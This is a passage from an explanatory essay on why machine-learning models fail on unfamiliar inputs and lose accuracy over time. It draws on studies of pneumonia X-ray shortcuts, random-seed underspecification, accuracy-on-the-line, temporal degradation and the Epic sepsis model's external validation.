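| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the site predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the network did at the training sites and the worse it did in Indiana. Anyone choosing among these five networks by ordinary test score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the site as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

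Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube doctors inserted to treat it. A network that relies on the tube might do well at hospitals everywhere but miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays were accurate on images from sources they had seen but performed poorly on images from new sources. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports a more extreme case in text, where a small language model trained to classify news as real or fake had an F1 score of 0.999 on a random test split. (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are flagged correctly with the share of relevant articles that the model finds.) On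 topics missing from the training data, the score averaged 0.26 over five training runs. Much of this drop came from a misplaced cut-off between "real" and "fake". The best cut-off for the new topics would have given a score of 0.80, but finding it requires already knowing whether some of the articles on those topics are real or fake.

### Fifty networks with the same score

Networks trained on the same data might all learn to use the hospital as a clue, because doing so lowers the error on those data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks from identical training procedures can also have different faults. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

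Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease to β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The early case counts determine this rate but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so both fit the early data. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second implies about 4.5%. The forecast may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the value of D at which the fitting program starts.

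A neural network has millions of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and chance plays a large part in setting them. The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet and changed only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies with the same ordinary score could easily score 17% and 22% on the pixelated images, and the ordinary score did not reliably predict which copy would do better.

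The spread depended on the kind of change. When the researchers brightened the images instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. It was 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. All the copies got about 26% of these photographs right, but two copies gave different answers to 51% of them on average, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since models that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. Even so, the answer to a given ObjectNet photograph often depended on the seed.

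A larger model that had first trained on another 300 million images was more accurate, and its copies disagreed on only 25% of ObjectNet images. But on images with altered contrast, its accuracy varied more between copies than ResNet-50's did, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8.

More recent work suggests that model size helps in some respects. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. Predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones. Large differences also still occur outside the training data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six versions of a speech recognition system that differed only in their seed. Their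 word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings like those in training, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. The version that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on the other collection.

### Accuracy on the line

So far, this evidence suggests that an ordinary test score is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, reached a much more encouraging result by comparing a wider range of models. They trained more than 3,000, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line:

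Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b.

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where it is harder to gain a percentage point. The numbers a and b depend on the shift but are the same for all the models. For example, if a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy gets about 78% on the shifted data, and a model with 95% gets about 87%. Anyone who knows the line can predict both losses.

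Researchers usually measure the fit by R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 across 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on a newly collected set of similar photographs, 0.996 across 219 ImageNet models tested on a new version of ImageNet, and 0.984 across 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind moved it along the line.

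Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation using a simplified problem. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions, and each model divides them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to any given boundary, so the move has little effect on accuracy. The scaling affects every model in the same way and produces a line with slope α/γ. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned, so it fails if the shift removes a clue they all depend on, as happened with the X-rays.

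Miller and colleagues see no clear contradiction between these results and the experiment with 50 seeds, partly because the strength of the trend varies from one shift to another in both studies. The range of models also matters. Suppose shifted accuracy varies across a large collection of models with a standard deviation of 15 points. A line that explains 99% of the variance still leaves a standard deviation of 1.5 points unexplained. That hardly matters for choosing between a model with 70% ordinary accuracy and one with 90%. But the 50 copies of ResNet-50 all had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so it could explain almost none of the variation in their shifted accuracy.

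### Where the relationship breaks down or reverses

Some exceptions are too large to be explained this way. In one test by Miller and colleagues, models looked for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained high after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. The line also fitted poorly when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, with an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93, which agrees with their theory.

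The relationship can even become negative, so that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that such reversals can also be hidden in results that look reassuring. They trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, using four collections of X-rays for training and a fifth as the shifted data. Across all 71,433 images in the fifth collection, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was +0.86. They then used a program to search for a large subset with the lowest possible correlation. It found a subset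 of 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

Most of the images can show the opposite trend to the whole set, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Model A has higher ordinary accuracy than model B. On the 77% subset, A gets 70% right and B gets 72%. On the remaining images, A gets 90% and B gets 60%. Overall, A scores about 75% and B about 69%, so A looks better, although B is better for most patients.

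A program that searches thousands of images for a subset with a negative correlation might find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset using some models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. The subset with the reversed correlation made up about half of a collection of online comments, but only 6% of a collection of sketches.

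The contents of these subsets are harder to describe. Certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were modestly more common in the X-ray subset (68%) than in all the images (61%). Many of the other datasets have no such background information. A negative correlation also describes only how the models rank, so it doesn't mean that any of them does badly on the subset. In the tumour data, all the models did better than chance even on the subset.

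### What engineers can forecast

The most dependable way to forecast a model's accuracy in a new setting is to collect some labelled examples there. If a model correctly reads 80% of 400 randomly chosen signs in fog, its accuracy in that kind of fog is probably between 76% and 84%. But labels can be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy without them.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Where accuracy follows a line, this agreement tends to follow nearly the same line, so engineers can measure the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy. The method relies on the accuracy trend, so it is least useful when that trend is absent, which is when engineers most need a warning.

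Forecasting how well a model will perform on unfamiliar data remains difficult, even with methods from 2025 and 2026. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of forecasting methods, found that they failed on datasets where subgroups carried strong misleading clues. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) explains why two common approaches fail. Forecasts based on a model's confidence go wrong if the model stays confident while making mistakes, and measures of how far the data have moved can't distinguish a harmless new background from a change in the features that identify an object. The paper's own method, which compares the internal pathways a model uses on old and new data, gave better forecasts on three sets of image benchmarks. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still describes the task as highly challenging.

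Engineers can forecast a loss of accuracy more easily when they know what will change and by how much. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies models that learn from several sources of data when the link between the source and the correct answer changes, as in the pneumonia experiment. Across five seeds, a model's accuracy on its worst group before the shift did not reliably predict its worst-group accuracy afterwards, but the size of the shift was a strong predictor. So if engineers know that moderate fog is coming and have measured its effect on similar models, they can reasonably estimate the average loss of accuracy.

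None of these methods can predict whether a model will get a particular strange input right. A forecast that a car will read 80% of foggy signs correctly may be exactly right, but engineers can't use it to determine whether the car will read the next one correctly. For a sign unlike anything in any test collection, they have no relevant average, and another copy of the model with the same test score may give a different answer.

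## How does a model that once worked lose accuracy over time?

A deployed model that nobody updates computes the same function on its last day as on its first. Its accuracy can still fall, because accuracy depends on the data as well as on the function. Write P_t(x, y) for the distribution at time t and R_t for the model's expected error under it. Between time 0 and a later time t, this error changes by

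R_t(f) − R_0(f) = Σ [P_t(x, y) − P_0(x, y)] · L(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over every possible pair of input and answer. If the distribution stays the same, every bracket is zero and the expected error can't change. If probability moves towards pairs that the model gets wrong, the error rises, and if it moves towards pairs that the model gets right, the error falls.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, define expected error in the same way and point out that a rising error doesn't always mean a better model exists. For example, if fog makes road signs unreadable, every sign-reading model gets worse and no replacement would help. A better model can also become possible without the old model's error rising. If a city adds a helpful plate beneath its signs, a new model could use it to do better, while the old model's error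 may stay level.

### What can change around a fixed model

A model can lose accuracy when its inputs change, as they did for the sign reader in the Norwegian winter. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) gives the example of a population whose average age rises. A model's overall accuracy then falls if it is less accurate on older patients' scans.

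The correct answer for the same input may also change. A hospital may revise its diagnostic protocol, or radiologists may change their minds about which marks on a scan indicate disease. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the related example of new treatment guidelines, which change how a patient's condition relates to what happens next.

Sometimes the equipment or software that supplies the model's inputs changes, while the patients and the medicine stay the same. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting blood glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A normal reading of 90 becomes 5, and a model that receives only the number cannot distinguish this from a reading of 5 in the old units, which would mean a patient close to death.

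Such changes can be much harder to notice. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI software that reads breast X-rays (mammograms). After an upgrade to the image processing, the software recalled about four times as many cases for further tests, although people could hardly see any difference in the images. Adjusting the software's cut-off brought the recall rate back to normal. The audit covered 498 mammography machines in the United Kingdom and found that a single type of machine could be running any of up to seven versions of its control software.

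Finally, a model can influence the data that engineers later use to judge it. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) notes that using a clinical model can affect the outcomes that hospitals record. Suppose a model flags 100 patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and 60 of them would develop it without treatment. If the model's warnings lead doctors to give early antibiotics that prevent 30 of those cases, the records show sepsis in only 30 of the 100, and the model's measured precision falls from 60% to 30%. A model's score can also be too high if doctors trust it too much and copy its diagnoses into the records, because its mistakes are then counted as correct.

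### Sudden, gradual and seasonal decline

Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, traced a large decline in performance to a change in record-keeping. They built models to predict sepsis six hours ahead from a Boston hospital's intensive care records, using inputs similar to those of two commercial systems. They trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010, then tested them on other patients from those years and on later patients. The scores below are AUCs for one type of neural network.

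| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, including diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Full set without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Age and six vital signs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

In October 2015, the hospital switched from one international system of diagnosis codes, ICD-9, to its successor, ICD-10. The network had learned only the old codes, so it couldn't use the new ones. Including the codes had barely improved predictions. When the researchers trained and tested networks on patients drawn at random from all years, the AUC was 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. Those tests also didn't reveal that the network would fail after the switch. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for studying shifts in data, warns that random splits can make a model look more robust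 than it is because they mix old and recent records.

The decline in the table looks gradual even though the switch was sudden, because the 2014–2016 group includes patients from before and after the switch. A monthly chart might have shown a sharp drop.

Removing the codes didn't prevent the later fall from 0.721 to 0.671. Over the years, staff took fewer microbiology samples early in a patient's stay. The study's definition of sepsis depended partly on when doctors ordered such samples, so this change in practice was at least part of the reason the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. The researchers couldn't obtain the commercial products, so these results don't describe them.

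Other declines are gradual even when measured frequently. *From Competition to Collaboration*, a 2026 study of language models and online forums, includes a classifier of questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The study reports that without retraining, the classifier's AUC fell steadily from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. By the end it ranked questions slightly worse than chance, so some of the patterns it had learned were now misleading.

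But some models stay accurate for longer than a year. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models that were each trained on one year of Hong Kong hospital data, from 2008 to 2017, and tested on patients from 2018. In predicting deaths, the model trained on 2017 data had an AUC of 0.878, and the one trained on 2008 data was only slightly lower at 0.852. The best model was trained on data from 2013.

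A seasonal decline in accuracy reverses without anyone changing the model. A model trained only on winter data may get worse as summer approaches and recover the following winter. An engineer who checks it only in January will miss the decline.

### Good rankings and wrong numbers

Whether a model has declined can also depend on which performance measure is used. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, studied a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, using only information recorded on arrival. They trained it on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then tested the unchanged model on another 455,496 visits, quarter by quarter, from 2018 to 2023.

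The AUC was 0.860 on the data from 2016 and 2017 and averaged 0.875 afterwards, so the model became slightly better at ranking patients by their probability of admission. But it became much worse at predicting how many beds the hospital would need, a number it calculated by adding up those probabilities. The average daily error rose from 0.035 beds to 7.42.

If every patient's probability rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change but the total does. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day, so an average bias of 3.6 percentage points is enough to produce an error of 7.4 beds. The starting figure of 0.035 beds is far smaller than ordinary day-to-day variation, presumably because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in this measure. If so, it measures persistent bias rather than the error on a typical day.

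The reasons for patients' visits shifted more than any other input. Every measure was at its worst in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19. A bed manager would call this model drift, even though the AUC alone might not reveal a problem.

Kopanitsa found a similar order of events in four clinical systems that a healthcare organisation had used for 18 to 24 months without changing them. In a system that predicts when patients will deteriorate, the AUC fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope fell much faster, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. In all four systems, calibration was worse when more inputs were missing but had no clear association with changes in patient demographics. This correlation doesn't prove that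 the missing inputs caused the decline.

A measure can also exaggerate a model's decline. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that a model's PR-AUC, a score that combines precision with the share of denials found, was 0.881 in the first month of testing but 0.777 over twelve months. However, the share of claims that insurers denied also fell, from 44.8% to 33.0%. Random guessing has a PR-AUC equal to that share, so its score would have dropped too. The ordinary AUC, which doesn't depend on how common denials are, fell by only 0.035.

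### Twenty thousand simulated deployments

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) looked for general patterns of decline. They used 32 datasets from four industries: two on the weather in Basel, four on waiting times at outpatient clinics, 15 on flight delays at US airports, and 11 on share prices. They paired each dataset with four standard types of model, making 128 pairs in total: a penalised linear regression, a random forest, boosted decision trees and a neural network.

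The study included only pairs of models and datasets in which the model initially did well, with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9, meaning that it explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the data. It also excluded datasets in which the quantity to be predicted changed abruptly, because it focused mainly on decline that users wouldn't expect.

The researchers ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training:

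E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 1 means no decline and 2 means that the squared error has doubled. How bad a doubling is depends on the starting point. If the spread of the data stays the same, doubling the error takes a model from an R² of 0.9 to 0.8, but it takes a model that started at 0.7 down to 0.4.

In the gradual pattern, relative error grew at most linearly, and in some cases it hardly grew for several years. In the explosive pattern, a model worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while the linear regression stayed accurate on the same dataset. In a third pattern, the typical error remained fairly low but the gap between the better and worse results widened, which someone monitoring only the median error would miss.

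Some errors also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even for flight delays and clinic waits, where the original data had no obvious seasonal pattern. A neural network for weather had a stronger error cycle, with higher peaks, when the researchers trained it on three months of data instead of a full year.

### Where the 91% comes from

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the pairs, which is 116 or 117 out of 128. They don't state in the main text how much the error had to rise to count as degradation, so a pair whose error rose by 5% might count the same as one whose error rose tenfold. They later use a limit of twice the original error, but for a different calculation, the probability that a model stays accurate.

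The 128 pairs are also far from independent. Each dataset appears four times, and 26 of the 32 datasets concern airports or shares, where one storm or market swing can affect many of them at once. The measure of error is also a problem for share prices. If a price doubles and the model is still wrong by 2%, its squared error quadruples and E_rel is 4, although an investor might reasonably consider the model as good as before. The captions for the explosive and widening patterns describe the data as having moderate, predictable growth.

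Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* applies the 91% figure to machine learning models in general. Delos' *AI Model Drift* states that drift affects 91% of "production AI models within 12 months", and credits a different source. If this is the same 91%, the wording is wrong, because Vela and colleagues simulated their deployments and didn't count failures within 12 months. Their experiment also included no language models or image classifiers, so it doesn't show how often those decline.

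### Can a model age if its data stay the same?

Vela and colleagues also make the stronger claim that degradation is a separate phenomenon, "triggered, but not entirely explained, by the underlying data concept drifts". This contradicts the formula at the start of this section if "drift" means any change in P(x, y). The claim can be true only if "drift" means changes that somebody has measured or can see.

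They argue that some models stayed accurate while the data drifted. The formula predicts this if the drift didn't move probability towards inputs those models get wrong. They also argue that some models failed without any particular change in the data. But they had checked for abrupt changes in the predicted quantity, and the relationship between inputs and answers can change while that quantity looks the same. For example, a chart of flight delays may look normal even if the worst delays have moved from the evening to the morning.

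Slow growth can also cause a sudden failure. A random forest predicts by averaging answers from its training data, so it can't predict anything higher than the highest of them. Suppose it learns from a year in which a share never closed above $100. When the price reaches $101, its prediction is at least $1 too low, and at $150 it is at least $50 too low. The squared error grows from at least 1 to at least 2,500, even though the price rose gradually. A linear regression might have followed the rise.

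Their remaining argument is that training the models at random dates should minimise the effect of any overall drift. But random dates don't remove the effect of a steady trend. If a price rises by $1 a month, it will be $6 higher six months after training, whichever month the model was trained in.

In one case, the disagreement is partly about words. A single year can be unusually warm even if the climate is stable, and a model trained on that year may learn its peculiarities and do worse when ordinary weather returns. The distribution of weather changed between those years even though it is stable over a century, so calling this "ageing without drift" is defensible only if P, the data distribution, describes the whole century.

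Vela and colleagues also show that the importance of particular inputs, such as a patient's age, varied over time and even changed direction. These results come from models trained at different dates, so they are evidence that the data changed. A single model's weights stay the same unless someone retrains it.

### Why some models decline faster than others

Two models can respond very differently to the same changing data, as Vela and colleagues point out. When the inputs to the Boston sepsis models in *AI Gone Astray* included diagnosis codes, the neural network lost 0.204 of AUC over the decade, while a simpler logistic regression lost 0.080. With age and vital signs alone, the network lost less than the logistic regression (0.016 versus 0.047).

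A change in the data can help one model and harm another. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify malignant breast lumps from ultrasound measurements of stiffness. They tested the models on 385 patients who had been measured with both the old and new versions of the ultrasound software. With the new version, the AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for logistic regression and from 0.872 to 0.934 for boosted decision trees, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third model, MARS. The patients were the same for both versions, so a different mix of patients can't explain the results.

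Holzinger and Colletti made a broader comparison of neural network designs in 2026. They used American school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025. The networks had to predict the student's recorded sex, the review's star rating, or the preprint's subject. For each dataset, they trained around 20 designs on all the data up to a cut-off date, tested them on every period, and repeated this for successive cut-offs. They measured decay as the difference between a model's performance on new examples from the last training period and its average performance on later periods.

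On the portraits, the accuracy of a large convolutional network, which looks for small local patterns anywhere in an image, fell from 92.7% to 79.0%. A small network with no built-in assumptions about how images are arranged fell only from 69.4% to 62.3%. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the more accurate networks rely on precise clues, and that these are the first to become unreliable as hairstyles, clothes and photographs change. They recommend choosing a model based on how long it will run before retraining, not just on its initial score.

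Low decay is a poor goal in itself, because a model that decays more can still be more accurate. The convolutional network lost almost twice as many points as the simple one but was still nearly 17 points more accurate on later portraits. The result was similar for reviews. The error of DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model that decayed the least, rose from 0.806 to 0.849. The error of a small recurrent network, which reads text word by word, rose more, from 0.681 to 0.797, but remained lower. The initially stronger models lost their lead only on reviews or portraits much later than the training data.

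For the preprints, the network's design made little difference, and most models lost about 3 points of AUC. The comparison also can't fully separate the effects of design and size, since the designs didn't all have the same number of adjustable weights.

All 21 model designs did worse on later years when trained on portraits up to 1944. But when trained on portraits up to 1978, 18 of them did better on later years than on 1978 itself, with the large convolutional network's accuracy rising from 85.9% to 91.4%. The 1978 portraits were evidently harder to classify than later ones, perhaps because of the hairstyles.

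## Are these really two different failures?

The sepsis network that Yang and colleagues tested on Boston patients lost accuracy over a decade, which is model drift. Much of the loss came from diagnosis codes that were missing from its training data, so the network was also failing on out-of-distribution inputs. Since one failure can be both, the two terms may not describe different things.

### Each can happen without the other

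One difference is that a single photograph can be out-of-distribution but can't show drift. Drift is a fall in average performance, and measuring that takes many inputs from at least two periods.

Each failure can also occur without the other. The data-collection cars never visited the few Alpine passes where the sign appears. A car that misreads the sign will do so on its first trip and on every later one, so its accuracy on the sign was poor from the start and hasn't declined.

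At the other extreme is pure concept drift, as with the town signs, which the model read correctly until parliament lowered the speed limit. Every photograph still looks normal. To make this exact, let s(x) be any score that a program computes from the image alone, and suppose an alarm goes off whenever s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. If P(x) is the same before and after the new law, then

P_after(s(x) > τ) = P_before(s(x) > τ).

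The alarm goes off exactly as often as before, whatever s is. A better detector wouldn't help, because the photographs don't show the new speed limit. A human driver who hadn't heard about the law would make the same mistake.

The Alpine sign is an unfamiliar input, while the town sign is a familiar input whose correct answer has changed. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in passing, listing concept drift and out-of-distribution samples as two categories of anomalous data. But it defines concept drift as any shift in the data that makes a model perform worse, which would also cover a sudden increase in unfamiliar signs.

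### The case for treating them as one

Many researchers start from dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, and treat time as one of its several causes. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives hospitals a checklist that groups the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. The population and setting group lists moving a model from a university hospital to a community hospital alongside new treatments, the seasons and new diseases. The checklist doesn't separate problems that exist on the first day from those that develop later, and it recommends retraining or adjusting the model for nearly all of them.

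The effects of time and place can be hard to separate. Clinicians told Yang and colleagues that practices at the Boston hospital might have changed because it had acquired other hospitals and formed partnerships with them. A merger brings in patients from other places, starting on a particular date.

Some researchers also treat change over time as a kind of change in setting. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested techniques designed for data from new settings on changes over time. It also estimated the harm from not updating a sepsis model. Among 100 intensive care patients from 2017 to 2019, a model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 would miss one more of the 11 sepsis cases than expected from its original performance, and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89 patients.

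*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) goes further and combines the two problems under the name "temporal out-of-distribution detection". Its system uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and has to recognise objects from a fixed list as their appearance changes over the years, while rejecting objects that aren't on the list. However, it handles the two problems in opposite ways. At each time step it recalculates what a typical image of each known class looks like so that it can keep accepting those classes, but it is always supposed to reject unknown ones. The task also excludes cases where the correct answer for the same input changes, because the list and the meaning of each class stay fixed.

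Catalogues of AI risks don't separate the two failures either. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines 65 existing classifications into one scheme with 24 categories, none of which is for drift. Both failures fit best under "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that don't perform reliably under varying conditions. The scheme also records whether each risk arises before or after deployment, but both failures arise after it, whether a system misreads a sign in its first minute of use or declines after two years. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, describes the same scheme and gives resilience to distribution shift as an example of a risk with no clearly defined time.

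This is only weak evidence that the failures are the same, because 24 categories covering everything from fraud to AI welfare must be coarse. An updated edition, *The AI risk repository* (2026), covers 1,725 risks and warns that researchers often use the same word for different problems.

### Two questions instead of one

Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask separately whether the input is unfamiliar and whether the problem exists from the first day of deployment.

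| | Exists from the first day | Appears later |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar input** | The sign on the Alpine passes | New diagnosis codes in Boston after October 2015 |
| **Familiar input, different answer** | A "50" sign in Dover, for a model trained in France | A town sign after the speed limit falls |

People who want to keep the failures separate tend to compare the Alpine sign with the town sign, which differ in both respects. The other two cases can be used to argue for merging them. The Boston codes caused model drift and were also out-of-distribution. The car in Dover drives at the wrong speed but has neither problem by the usual definitions, since the sign is familiar and the model never worked in Britain.

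A model can fail on its first day of use because the world has changed since its training data was collected. Suppose developers collect data in 2015 and finish a model in 2017, and a hospital installs it in 2019. If treatment changed in 2018, the model fails from the start. Nobody at the hospital would see its performance decline, although the cause is the same as for a model that gets worse while in use.

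### The same error rate from different causes

Naiknaware and Sekeh describe the data a model meets as a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If q is the share of unfamiliar inputs, e_in is the error rate on familiar inputs and e_out is the error rate on unfamiliar ones, the total error rate is

error = (1 − q) × e_in + q × e_out.

Suppose a sign reader at first misreads 2% of familiar signs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and one sign in a thousand is unfamiliar. The table shows three ways its total error rate could roughly triple.

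| Situation | q | e_in | e_out | Total error | Share of errors on unfamiliar signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.1% | 2% | 40% | 2.0% | 2% |
| More unfamiliar signs | 10% | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 69% |
| Concept drift | 0.1% | 6% | 40% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Some of each | 5% | 4% | 40% | 5.8% | 34% |

An engineer who knows only the total error can't tell these situations apart, but they call for different responses. If the company passed every unfamiliar sign to a person who always reads it correctly, the total error would fall from 5.8% to 1.8% when 10% of signs are unfamiliar. Under concept drift, it would fall only from 6.03% to 5.99%.

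In the mixed case, the total rises by 3.8 percentage points. As long as e_out stays the same, we can split the rise using

change in error = (q′ − q)(e_out − e_in) + (1 − q′)(e_in′ − e_in),

where a prime marks the later value. The extra unfamiliar signs account for 0.049 × 38, or about 1.9 points, and the worse performance on familiar signs accounts for 0.95 × 2, which is also 1.9 points. It would be arbitrary to call this failure one thing or the other.

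The formula has limits. If 10% of signs had been unfamiliar from the start, the error rate would always have been 5.8%, which is a serious problem but not drift. A rise in e_in doesn't prove concept drift either. In the Norwegian winter, for example, the sign reader's error rose only because night scenes became more common. And q depends on where we draw the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar, which is somewhat arbitrary.

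### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use for patient records. Its sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates that score throughout the hospital stay. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

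In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model at their hospital, which had not supplied any of the training data. The test covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and the AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

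This looks like a model failing at an unfamiliar hospital, where nobody had shown it to be reliable, but its training data were also at least three years old. Without a score from Michigan in 2015, we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the new hospital and how much from the age of the data.

Later tests suggest that age alone is a poor explanation. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, with differences between hospitals far larger than chance would produce. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original model at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, using the same definition of sepsis at each. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The best result was slightly above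 the range that Epic had originally reported, although the training data were by then about a decade old. (Their patients included many short emergency visits, which probably made high-risk patients easier to pick out.)

The Michigan researchers and Epic also disagreed about how to determine which patients had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher says Epic's analysis isn't wrong but identifies sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise. Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures could therefore come from different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients.

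Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found another problem, which has nothing to do with unfamiliar patients or the passing of time. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital from 2018 to 2020 and changed only which of the model's predictions counted:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
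| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before doctors ordered tests or treatment for possible sepsis | 0.47 |

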